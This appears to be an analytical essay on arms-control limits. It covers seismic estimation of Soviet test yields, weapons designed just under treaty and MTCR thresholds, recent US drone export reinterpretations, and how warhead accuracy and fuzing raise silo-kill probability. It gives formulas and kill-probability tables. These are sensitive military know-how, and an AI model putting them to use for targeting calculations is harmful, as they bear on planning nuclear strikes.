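A is the size of the largest swing in the first few seconds, in nanometres of ground movement. T is the time one swing takes, usually about a second, and B is a correction for distance. A single station's reading can easily be wrong by 0.3 or 0.4 of a unit, because rock structures focus some waves and scatter others. Correcting for each station's known bias reduces the spread to between 0.1 and 0.15, and averaging many stations reduces it further.

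They then convert the magnitude into a yield:

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Because the scale is logarithmic, small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. If b is 0.79, a magnitude 0.1 too high makes the estimated yield about a third too large.

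The kiloton, like the ton in the Washington treaty, needed a definition. "A thousand tons of TNT" was too vague, since measurements of TNT's energy vary and there are three kinds of ton, so both countries defined the kiloton as a trillion calories. But they had no precise common rule for how quickly energy had to be released to count towards the yield, so their figures for identical explosions might have differed slightly.

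### One magnitude, two yields

The constant a depends on the rock deep under the test site. The mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan absorbs less. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and applying the Nevada formula there would overestimate its yield.

American scientists had encountered this problem before the treaty existed. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

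The American constants are classified, but a published formula for Shagan River, the area of the Kazakhstan site where the largest tests took place, uses a = 4.48 and b = 0.79. Calculations in the Office of Technology Assessment's study used a difference of 0.35 between the two countries' sites. Subtracting that from 4.48 gives an approximate Nevada formula with a = 4.13. Suppose stations around the world agree on a magnitude of 6.20 for a Soviet test.

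| Correction for the site | Formula | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None, as if the test were in Nevada | m = 4.13 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y | 417 kilotons |
| Half the difference | m = 4.305 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y | 250 kilotons |
| The full difference | m = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y | 150 kilotons |

The first row shows a gross violation and the last a lawful test. More stations would not help choose between them, because every station would record the same enlarged signal.

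Seismologists could estimate the difference without Soviet help by comparing P waves with waves that travel along the surface and largely avoid the hot rock. For explosions with surface waves of equal magnitude, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 higher at the Soviet sites than in Nevada. Measurements of heat flow and of wave speeds under the western United States supported the same conclusion. This evidence was good but indirect, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could check it against a Soviet explosion of known size.

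### The accusations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed a correction for the test site. But the panel chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. With that correction, a test at exactly the limit would have been estimated at about 250 kilotons, as the middle row of the table shows.

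Critics of the treaty thought even this correction was too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, treated the correction as a way of making Soviet violations disappear. Its stronger argument was based on comparing the tests with each other, which analysts can do whatever correction they use, because waves from explosions at one site pass through the same rock. The tests after 1978 appeared about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the later tests were within the limit, the earlier ones must have been below 75 kilotons, and the institute found it hard to believe that the Soviets had used only half their allowance for nearly three years.

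The comparison was sound, but it could establish only a ratio. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that yields in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and mentioned speculation that the Soviets had moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Either could explain a rise from 75 to 150 kilotons as well as a rise from 150 to 300. Longshot had shown the need for a correction twelve years before Carter's officials adopted it, which counts against the claim that the correction was a political invention.

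The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress in several reports that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Seismologists who used the full correction reached a different answer. From P waves alone, they estimated that the six largest Kazakhstan tests between 1976 and 1986 had yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface waves where available lowered the average to 150. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, Sykes argued that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields and that the treaty had held back Soviet warhead development.

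A comparison with American tests is perhaps more persuasive, because it does not require complete confidence in the correction. With a somewhat smaller correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit, as did about the same number of American tests when analysts applied the same method to them. If both countries were testing up to 150 kilotons, random error would put some of each country's estimates above the limit.

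### What "a factor of two" meant

American officials described their seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two. By convention this meant that for a test of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would lie between 75 and 300. More than half would lie between 118 and 190. A 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 or less. Yet in 1987 a Defense Department witness told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be 300, and made this sound likely.

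The Office of Technology Assessment then multiplied the odds, giving one chance in 1,600 for two such tests and one in 64,000 for three. Those figures are too reassuring for the Soviet site at the time, because they assume that the errors in the estimates are independent. According to the same study, most of the uncertainty came from the site correction, and an error there would push every estimate in the same direction. If the Americans had subtracted too much for the site, a series of oversized tests could have looked legal.

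To exploit this, though, Soviet officials would have had to know that American estimates were too low, and the public accusations gave them every reason to think the opposite. They would also have had to fool several kinds of wave at once. Combining methods with independent errors reduces the random part of the uncertainty. If each is good to a factor K, then Z of them together are good to

F = K^(1/√Z)

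Combining three methods, each accurate to a factor of two, would give an estimate accurate to a factor of 1.5. At Nevada, where the yields were known, estimates from P waves alone were accurate to a factor of 1.45, and combining them with two other measures improved this to 1.33. The study concluded that a combined method would initially be accurate to a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6 at the Soviet site, and to 1.3 after calibration with explosions of known yield.

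### The cable and the Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure each large test on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one holding the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface measure how fast it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from the wave's speed, using a formula that allows for the surrounding rock.

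The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3, the same as calibrated seismology. CORRTEX infers yield from the motion of rock, as seismology does, though the administration called it a direct method. According to van der Vink and Paine, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for yields near the limit. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, the estimates ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons, depending on which milliseconds of data the analyst used. When analysts narrowed that choice using their experience with that rock, the estimates averaged 60 kilotons.

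CORRTEX also works only if the testing country allows access to the site, so it cannot detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a full test ban promoted it for that reason, to use up years of negotiation, and they quote a former Pentagon official who described the strategy that way. Neither was neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. But the official's account is hard to explain away.

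The two governments tried the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. For the American test, in Nevada, the press reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, but American officials said the true yield was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned.

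The readings were at most 16% above the planned yield, well within CORRTEX's claimed margin of error. So the American officials were probably right that a measurement above 150 kilotons did not show a violation. Seismologists had said the same about Soviet tests for years.

### Slight breaches, and ratification

The negotiators had to allow for errors in predicting yields as well as in measuring them. A new device designed for 145 kilotons may release 155. The two governments therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. Officials nicknamed this understanding the "whoops" clause, and it went to the Senate with the treaty in 1976.

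It did not say how large a slight breach could be. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to policing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where officers ignore a reading of 58.7 but write a ticket above 65. By that analogy, an estimate of 160 kilotons would not suggest a violation, and an inspector would need an estimate of something like 180 or 190 to conclude that one was likely. A government could abuse this tolerance once or twice, so the study advised setting thresholds where a small excess would have no special military value. Without any tolerance, a country that wanted to avoid accusations would have had to test well below the limit.

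The Senate consented to ratification without opposition in September 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the new protocol provided for both seismic and on-site shock-wave measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and for inspections of those above 35.

Much of the delay came from a circular problem in the original treaty. Its protocol required each country to share the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have supplied the missing constant. But this exchange was to happen only after ratification, and senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the yield estimates. The governments exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect. By 1990 the Bush administration had softened "likely violation" to a statement about what "past evidence suggested".

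An outsider can measure the signal unaided but still needs a few true yields from the country under suspicion to calibrate it. The Heritage Foundation had warned that the Soviets could report false yields for the calibration tests and so make all their other tests look smaller. This was a good reason to have foreign scientists measure one or two explosions themselves with CORRTEX instead of trusting the reported figures. Seismometers abroad could then measure the rest. The calibration would apply only to the area of similar rock around those explosions, so both countries also had to keep their tests inside agreed sites.

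In 1987 the Soviets offered to let Americans calibrate their test site. The calibration would have applied to old recordings as well as new ones, so the offer would have been strange if they had been testing at 300 kilotons for a decade. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its new measurement rules came into force.

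## Recognising weapons designed just under the limit

After correcting for the rock under Kazakhstan, seismologists estimated that the six largest Soviet tests there between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons, which was the treaty limit. Soviet designers were evidently working up to that limit. The most common sign that a limit is influencing design is a cluster of weapons at the legal maximum, with few or none slightly above it.

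Weapons clustered just under a limit do not prove wrongdoing, because the limit may be keeping designers from building the bigger weapons they want. But the designers may also have kept most of the power the limit was meant to deny them, or be able to restore it cheaply whenever they choose.

### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

Few new cruisers came close to 10,000 tons in the years just before 1922, when the Washington treaty made that the limit. Most weighed between 4,000 and 7,500 tons and carried guns of about 6 inches. Britain's Hawkins class, on which the negotiators based their limits, was unusually large. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, navies soon adopted the maximum as the standard. The treaty's five signatories began 59 cruisers with 8-inch guns while the naval treaties were in force, and 53 had a nominal displacement of about 10,000 tons. The other six were four early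 Japanese ships and two British ones that the Admiralty had made smaller to save money.

Navies had good reasons to build to the limit. Until 1930 no treaty limited a navy's total cruiser tonnage, so building larger ships cost more money but didn't reduce the number it was allowed. An admiral who ordered an 8,000-ton cruiser also had to expect that it might face a 10,000-ton one. Britain probably lost most from this, because it wanted about 70 cruisers and would have preferred many cheaper ships.

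The admirals insisted on 8-inch guns and speeds of 32 knots or more, so armour was limited to whatever remained of the 10,000 tons. Suppose a cruiser's hull takes 5,000 tons, the engines 2,300, the guns and ammunition 1,200, and the crew and stores 700. That leaves 800 tons for armour. If the designer saves 500 tons by welding the hull instead of riveting it, and 300 tons with lighter boilers and turbines, the ship can carry twice as much armour with the same guns.

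Real designs changed in a similar way. The French *Duquesne* of 1928 carried eight 8-inch guns at nearly 34 knots, with only about 30 mm of plate around its magazines. The *Algérie*, completed six years later, carried the same number of guns behind a 110 mm belt. Its builders welded much of the hull and accepted about three knots less speed. American designers increased the armour beside the engines from 2.5 inches in the *Pensacola* to 5 inches in the *New Orleans* class, which entered service four years later.

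Ship designs also changed when negotiators changed the limits. After the 1930 treaty restricted the number of heavy cruisers, the United States built light cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons with fifteen 6-inch guns. When the 1936 treaty lowered the maximum for light cruisers to 8,000 tons, Britain designed its Fiji class to the new limit.

### Eleven-inch guns on a cruiser's weight

The Versailles treaty of 1919 let Germany replace its old battleships only with ships of up to 10,000 tons. The Allies expected this to produce slow vessels for coastal defence, since a modern battleship weighed about three times as much. But the article that set the weight did not limit their guns.

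The *Deutschland*, which entered service in 1933, carried six 11-inch guns at 28 knots, and its diesel engines gave it a range of about 10,000 nautical miles. British newspapers called it a "pocket battleship". German builders welded most of the hull, which reportedly saved 15% of its weight, and gave the ship only a cruiser's armour, with a belt about 80 mm thick. The ship still exceeded the limit by about 600 tons, and its two sisters exceeded it by more.

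Each of the *Deutschland*'s 11-inch shells weighed about 300 kg, against 116 kg for a British 8-inch shell. The larger guns fired more slowly, so the *Deutschland* and a British heavy cruiser could fire roughly the same weight of shell per minute. But the German shells had a longer range, and no cruiser's armour could reliably stop them. In 1933 hardly any ship apart from Britain's three battlecruisers could both catch the *Deutschland* and outgun it.

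Under the Washington Treaty, the guns of Germany's *Deutschland* class would have made the ships count as capital ships, so a signatory could not have built them as cruisers. Germany offered to give up the design in return for a place in the Washington system, but France refused and in 1932 began building the 26,500-ton *Dunkerque* to hunt the new ships.

The pocket battleships were less formidable than their nickname suggested. In December 1939 the *Admiral Graf Spee* met three British cruisers off the River Plate. It crippled the largest, but its own damage forced it into Montevideo, and its crew sank it four days after the battle. The three cruisers together weighed nearly twice as much as the German ship, so even total tonnage was a fair guide to the outcome.

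### Missiles at 280 and 290 kilometres

Missile exporters have a similar reason to stay just below the Missile Technology Control Regime's threshold of a 500 kg payload carried 300 km. Russia offers foreign buyers a version of its Iskander ballistic missile with a 280 km range and a 480 kg warhead. India and Russia advertised BrahMos, the supersonic cruise missile they developed together, with a range of 290 km.

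| Missile | Range | Warhead | Source of the range figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-E, for export | 280 km | 480 kg | Advertised |
| Iskander-M, Russian army | Up to 500 km | 480 to 700 kg | Stated by Russia |
| BrahMos, until 2016 | 290 km | 200 to 300 kg | Advertised |
| BrahMos, extended range | About 450 km | 200 to 300 kg | Stated by India after a 2017 test |

All these ranges come from the makers or their governments, not from outside tracking. The range of the Russian army's version reflects a separate limit, because the INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 km or more.

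BrahMos had reason to stay at 290 km even though its warhead is well under 500 kg, because a missile that can fly 300 km needs an export licence whatever it carries. According to Spector (2018), *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, the regime's members added that rule after they learned that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads. Russia belonged to the regime and India did not, so a longer range would have embarrassed their partnership.

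India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016. Nine months later it tested a BrahMos with a stated range of 450 km. Membership gives a country no right to other members' missile technology, but it made Russia's help much easier to defend. The quick change suggests that engineers had left much of the missile's range unused, though neither government has published enough to prove it. Rana (2026), in *After Philippines & Vietnam, BrahMos export queue swells*, reports that the missile had no foreign buyer until 2022 and now has two under contract, and that Moscow has a say in every sale. Jagran's *ब्रह्मोस हुआ ग्लोबल* (2026) describes plans for a variant with a range of 1,500 km.

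### South Korea's moving limit

The United States agreed with South Korea to limit South Korean ballistic missiles, and relaxed the limits in steps. Each time, South Korea built missiles up to the new limit. The ranges below are those South Korea announced.

| Year | Limit on ballistic missiles | What South Korea built under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km with 500 kg | Hyunmoo-1, about 180 km |
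| 2001 | 300 km with 500 kg | Hyunmoo-2A, 300 km |
| 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg | Hyunmoo-2B, 500 km, and Hyunmoo-2C, 800 km |
| 2017 | 800 km, any payload | Hyunmoo-4, 800 km with about two tonnes |
| 2021 | None | Hyunmoo-5, with a warhead of about eight tonnes |

Tom Karako, a missile-defence analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates the 300 km step to 1997 in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, but Spector dates it to 2001. Karako sees the final abolition as recognition of what South Korea could already build.

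The 2017 change had already made the range limit ineffective. A missile that carries two tonnes for 800 km will fly much further with a quarter of the load, so without a payload limit, the range limit restricted only the range South Korea stated in the specification. The guidelines also allowed cruise missiles of any range if they carried no more than 500 kg. South Korea developed one with a range of 1,500 km while its ballistic missiles were still limited to 300 km.

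The regime's own 300 km threshold was also based on Korea. Karako reprints Speier's account of a Pentagon meeting on 3 June 1983, where officials estimated the shortest range that would interest a military planner in Korea, allowing for launchers placed well back from the border.

### What the threshold caught and missed

The officials at that meeting had wanted to use accuracy as a third criterion, alongside range and payload. They proposed controlling missiles that would land half their warheads within 10 km of the target, because a larger miss would noticeably reduce the damage a 20-kiloton bomb did to a spread-out city. Negotiators later kept the 10 km figure in the rules for guidance systems, but only range and payload determine whether a complete missile falls in Category I, the strictest group.

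The 500 kg payload threshold for Category I made sense while the main fear was a crude nuclear warhead on a missile like the Scud. Precise guidance has since made much smaller warheads useful. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone carries about 150 kg, including small laser-guided bombs, and Iran's Shahed-136 carries about 50 kg for well over 1,000 km. Both payloads are far below 500 kg, so both drones fall outside Category I.

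The American Reaper, a propeller-driven drone used for surveillance and strikes, can carry about 1,700 kg and fly some 1,850 km, far above the Missile Technology Control Regime's threshold of 500 kg and 300 km. The Global Hawk, which carries cameras and radar, also exceeds the threshold. An F-16 fighter is faster than the Reaper and carries several times its load, and some versions can deliver nuclear bombs, but the regime does not cover it because it has a pilot. Karako writes that the threshold also held up sales of Israel's Arrow 3 missile interceptor, because a buyer could in principle turn its booster into a ground-attack weapon.

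### Washington's reinterpretations, 2020 to 2026

In March 2018 the United States asked the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime to treat drones slower than 800 km/h more leniently. The regime changes its rules only by consensus, and after more than two years of meetings the members had not agreed. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for the policy, blamed "foot-dragging by some" in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) and announced that Washington would apply the speed rule to its own exports anyway. The regime's guidelines set a "strong presumption" against Category I sales, and he argued that a government may decide when the facts overcome it.

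The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Reaper and the Global Hawk among the drones affected. The Biden administration kept the speed rule and, in January 2025, allowed more flexibility on some Category I missiles and space rockets for partners with strong export controls (memorandum summarised by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). In September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone sales much as it does fighter aircraft sales. According to Reuters (2025), this cleared the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 Reapers.

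In January 2026 the Commerce Department, which licenses civilian drone exports, let companies send long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close allies without an individual licence, provided the drones could not carry 500 kg for 300 km (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, 2026). In August it raised the endurance at which national security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours. According to the law firm Steptoe, drones with less than three hours' endurance and a range under 300 km can now go to most destinations without a licence. Stricter controls still apply to any drone with a range of 300 km or more, and the 500 kg test stays in place.

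Manufacturers now have a reason to build drones that fly for two hours and fifty minutes. The department also foresaw that buyers might order a cheap, short-endurance drone just to get its advanced thermal camera, so it kept stricter controls on drones with such equipment. On 18 August the White House published a strategy that leaves room to ease missile-technology limits further for the closest allies, according to *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

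### The case for loosening, and against

Ford mainly argued that the 1987 threshold no longer matched the danger. In Ford's view, slow drones met the definition but were poor vehicles for a nuclear weapon, and refusing to sell them left the market to suppliers with fewer scruples. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) gives the point about suppliers some support, citing press and expert reports that China, which is not a member, has exported drones above the threshold.

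Karako wants to go much further and replace the presumption of refusal with a presumption of approval for close allies, for missiles as well as drones. He argues that American refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own drone and missile industries. He also blames the regime for Ukraine flying Turkish rather than American drones in February 2022. That example is weaker than it looks, because Turkey is itself a member of the regime and its TB2 drone is light enough to escape the strict rules. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, also cites a Reuters report that Washington withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

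Opponents have worried that a buyer could convert a large drone into a cruise missile, although the Congressional Research Service notes that RAND studies from 2014 and 2018 played down this risk. Close allies also objected when Washington acted alone in 2020 (Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*). The more serious objection came from Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, who warned in 2018 that an exception for drones would make it easier to relax the rules for conventionally armed missiles later. The 2025 memorandum did relax them for some missiles, and the 2026 strategy raises the possibility of relaxing them further, although the war in Ukraine might have produced the same result without the drone exception.

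Spector gives the best reason for keeping a firm limit. Diplomats used the 300 km and 500 kg standard to press Argentina, South Africa, several eastern European states and others to give up missile programmes or stocks, and most countries still have no missiles that exceed it. Karako prefers a rule based on who the buyer is, which would fit the danger better but would be harder to hold other exporters to.

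### Telling harmless clustering from the other kind

Weapons built right at a cap are a sign that it is working, as long as the cap limits what matters. By this test, the cap on treaty cruisers worked fairly well. After the treaties lapsed, the United States built the Baltimore class, which had the same nine 8-inch guns as most of its earlier heavy cruisers but weighed about 14,500 tons. So the cap had been holding American cruisers well below the size their designers wanted. The Versailles limit fails the test because Germany put battleship-calibre guns on ships of the permitted weight.

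Clustering under a trigger is more worrying, because weapons just below it escape the extra scrutiny. An AI developer can avoid scrutiny in the same way by stopping training just short of a compute threshold. The problem is worse when crossing the line would add little power. Extending a missile's range from 280 km to 300 km takes only about 3.5% more speed and increases the area it can reach from one launch site by 15%. The 280 km Iskander-E is therefore nearly as useful as a missile that MTCR members should almost never sell.

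The payload limit is no more reliable than the range limit. The 1983 officials relied on an estimate that the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear state could build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The Iskander-E's advertised payload of 480 kg falls within that estimate. A threshold would have to be below 450 kg to exclude every warhead in the estimate, and even that would not stop a country that built a lighter warhead than expected.

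Inspectors should also ask how quickly the owner could exceed the limit. BrahMos did so in nine months, and the increase from 290 km to 450 km multiplied the area within reach by 2.4. Asking this would also have exposed Japan's Mogami class, which counted as light cruisers because their fifteen guns were 6.1-inch, but which Japan had designed to take larger guns later. In 1939 and 1940, no longer bound by the treaties, Japan refitted the ships with ten 8-inch guns each, whose shells were more than twice as heavy. That gave it four heavy cruisers beyond the twelve allowed by the 1930 treaty.

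## Recognising what the number leaves out: accuracy and nuclear yield

When Japan put bigger guns on its *Mogami* cruisers, it changed gun size, which the naval treaties counted, but nuclear missiles gained much of their later power from accuracy, which the 150-kiloton test limit did not cover. A warhead that lands close to a small, hardened target needs far less yield to destroy it.

### Why yield suited cities

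The blast from an explosion spreads out through a volume, and volume grows as the cube of the radius. The distance r at which the blast still has a given pressure therefore grows only as the cube root of the yield Y, and the area destroyed grows as the square of that distance:

r ∝ Y^(1/3)

area ∝ Y^(2/3)

Multiplying a warhead's yield by eight doubles its radius of destruction and quadruples the area it destroys. Analysts allow for this by counting *equivalent megatons*, the yield in megatons (millions of tons of TNT) raised to the power two-thirds. A nine-megaton warhead has 4.3 equivalent megatons, while nine one-megaton warheads total nine.

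Yield converted in this way is a fair measure of a weapon used against a city. A one-megaton air burst wrecks ordinary houses out to six or seven kilometres, so a missile that misses the city centre by one kilometre does nearly as much damage as one that hits it.

A missile silo is a much smaller and stronger target than a city. It is a concrete-lined shaft with a heavy lid. Engineers rate it by the blast pressure it can survive, in pounds per square inch (psi). Houses collapse at about 5 psi, but a silo may survive 2,000. According to figures in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985), a one-megaton explosion would have to be within about 310 metres to destroy a silo that strong, so the silo would survive the one-kilometre miss that made no difference to the city.

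### What halving the miss is worth

The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is its *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half its warheads land. Analysts combine it with yield in an index of *lethality*:

k = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is in megatons and CEP in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1,852 metres). The top of the fraction is proportional to the area within which an explosion would destroy the silo, and the bottom to the area over which the warheads scatter.

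Halving the CEP multiplies k by four. Getting the same gain from yield alone takes 4^(3/2) = 8 times the yield. A one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 400 metres therefore has the same k as a 125-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 200 metres, or a 16-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 100 metres. (Leitenberg mistakenly writes that halving the CEP raises k eightfold.)

The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

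P = 1 − 0.5^(k / k₅₀)

where k₅₀ is the lethality that gives an even chance against a silo of that strength. For a 1,000 psi silo, Leitenberg's figures are 21 for an even chance, 71 for 90% and 143 for 99%, so the last nine points cost as much as the first ninety. For a 2,000 psi silo, k₅₀ is about 35.

The table applies this to four American warheads. The yields and accuracies of the modern ones come from *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017). The Titan II entered service in 1963. Published estimates for it vary, and the table uses round figures.

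| Missile | Yield of one warhead | CEP | Equivalent megatons | k | Chance of destroying a 2,000 psi silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II | 9,000 kilotons | 1,300 m | 4.3 | 9 | 16% |
| Minuteman III | 300 kilotons | 160 m | 0.45 | 60 | 70% |
| Trident II, smaller warhead | 100 kilotons | 100 m | 0.22 | 74 | 77% |
| Trident II, larger warhead | 455 kilotons | 100 m | 0.59 | 203 | 98% |

The Titan's warhead had 90 times the yield of the smaller Trident warhead and could have destroyed about twenty times as much of a city, but it was only about a fifth as effective against a missile silo.

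The other side can reduce these chances by strengthening its silos. Leitenberg gives one Minuteman III warhead a 97% chance of destroying a 300 psi silo, 59% at 2,000 psi and 26% at 10,000 psi. He concludes that the right index depends on the target: equivalent megatons for cities, kill probability for silos, and a plain count of warheads for small, unprotected targets.

### Why nobody capped accuracy

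Foreign observers can often track where a test warhead lands, but they do not know exactly where its owner was aiming. Small errors in the estimated CEP have large effects on k because the formula squares the CEP. An analyst who believes a missile's CEP is 160 metres when it is really 200 will overstate k by 56%. Leitenberg notes that several analysts published different values of k for the same forces because they assumed different accuracies.

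Some institutions responded by leaving accuracy out. The 1976–1977 edition of *The Military Balance*, the International Institute for Strategic Studies' yearly survey, compared the superpowers by warheads, equivalent megatons and payload. It gave no figures for k because it considered accuracy estimates unreliable. It also left bombers out of its count of equivalent megatons, although they carried half of America's deliverable yield. Leitenberg objected that both omissions made the United States look weaker than it was, and that usable accuracy estimates had been in print since 1974.

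Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025) uses a dataset by the political scientist Kyungwon Suh that lists warheads, equivalent megatons and an index of power against hard targets separately for each country. Keeping all three indicators is better than choosing one.

### Less yield, more danger to silos

The American stockpile shows how far yield diverged from the ability to destroy missile silos. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists the stockpile's total yield for every year from 1945. The averages below are those totals divided by the number of warheads.

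| Year | Total yield, megatons | Average per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 17,546 | 3.2 megatons |
| 1960 | 20,491 | 1.1 megatons |
| 1974 | 8,325 | 290 kilotons |
| 1994 | 2,375 | 216 kilotons |

Total U.S. megatonnage had already fallen by 59% from its peak when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the test limit treaty in 1974, so it cannot explain most of the decline. The United States was retiring its huge early bombs anyway. The largest, at 25 megatons, left service in 1976, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Megatonnage of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) points out that the Soviet total stayed considerably higher in the later Cold War.

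Meanwhile the threat to silos grew. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If all of that improvement came from accuracy, the formula implies that the CEP shrank to about a fifth of its 1985 value. Getting the same improvement from yield alone would have taken about 120 times the yield. Between 1985 and 1994, the total yield of the American stockpile fell by more than half.

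Engineers also learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The Minuteman II carried one warhead of about 1.2 megatons. From 1970 its successor, the Minuteman III, carried three of 170 kilotons. Total yield per missile fell by 58%, but equivalent megatons fell by only 18%, from 1.13 to 0.92, and the missile could attack three silos instead of one. But the carrier that releases the warheads, together with any decoys, can take up a third to a half of a missile's throw-weight, according to Leitenberg.

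Multiple warheads also increased the advantage of striking first. Suppose each side has missiles with ten warheads apiece. An attacker can fire one missile and aim two warheads at each of five silos. If each warhead has a 77% chance of destroying its silo, a pair has a 95% chance, so the attacker uses ten warheads and can expect to destroy nearly fifty. Leitenberg reports that by the early 1980s the Soviet Union had enough accurate warheads on land-based missiles to aim two at every American silo. The United States did not have enough to do the same to the more numerous Soviet silos.

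He also thought that such calculations exaggerated what either side could do. Some missiles fail. A guidance error may shift a whole group of warheads to one side of the target, which the CEP does not measure. The first explosions may destroy warheads arriving behind them. And the defender may launch its missiles before the attack lands, so that the attacker's warheads hit empty silos.

### The fuze on American submarine warheads

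Even the improved index does not reflect a change to one American warhead. The W76, the 100-kiloton warhead in the table, used to explode at a fixed height, so one flying slightly too far would pass over a silo and explode beyond it. In 2009 the Navy began receiving a version with a new fuze. While the warhead is still in space, the fuze compares the warhead's height with the planned path and uses the difference to choose when to explode. A warhead that would have overshot can then explode above the silo, near enough to destroy it.

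Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the new fuze raised the chance of destroying a 10,000 psi silo from about half to 86%, and a 2,000 psi silo from 83% to 99%. (The table's 77% for the old fuze comes from a cruder formula.) The yield and the CEP stayed the same, so k did too. The researchers also estimate that the share of American submarine warheads able to threaten hardened silos rose from about 20% to 100% in a decade.

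The START II arms treaty, signed in 1993, would have abolished the Air Force's best weapon against missile silos, the ten-warhead MX missile, and the Navy had only 400 of its larger warheads. According to Kristensen and colleagues, this is why the United States improved the Navy's smaller warhead. START II never came into force, but the United States retired the MX anyway.

The claim that the fuze "triples the killing power" of the force is true if a planner insists on an 86% chance of destroying each of the hardest silos, which used to take three warheads and now takes one. A planner who sends one warhead to each silo would destroy a little less than twice as many silos as before.

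Their central example is an attack on all 136 of Russia's silo-based missiles, with two warheads for each. They calculate that about 3 silos would survive if every attacking missile worked, compared with about 34 under the old fuze. If only 90% worked, and failures were independent, about 7 silos would survive, and at 80% about 13. A single Russian SS-18 can carry ten warheads, so the survivors could still do terrible damage.

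The study concedes that Russian officers must already have expected to lose their silos to American land-based missiles. Its stronger argument is that submarines can fire from much closer, leaving Russia an estimated 15 minutes' warning or less, against about 30 for the United States. This shorter warning could push Moscow towards launching on a false alarm.

Russia also has missiles on submarines and trucks. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimates that at least about 450 Russian warheads, and perhaps 1,240, would survive an American attack. That makes a disarming strike look hopeless, though it does not show that Russian planners feel safe.

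Lieber and Press accept that silos have become vulnerable but are less sure that this is bad. They think the ability to destroy an enemy's weapons might deter war or limit the damage if one began, but admit it could also fuel an arms race. They warn treaty writers that once accuracy is high, cutting warheads also cuts the number of targets an attacker has to hit, so a lower cap may leave both sides less secure.

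### What the 150-kiloton limit restrained

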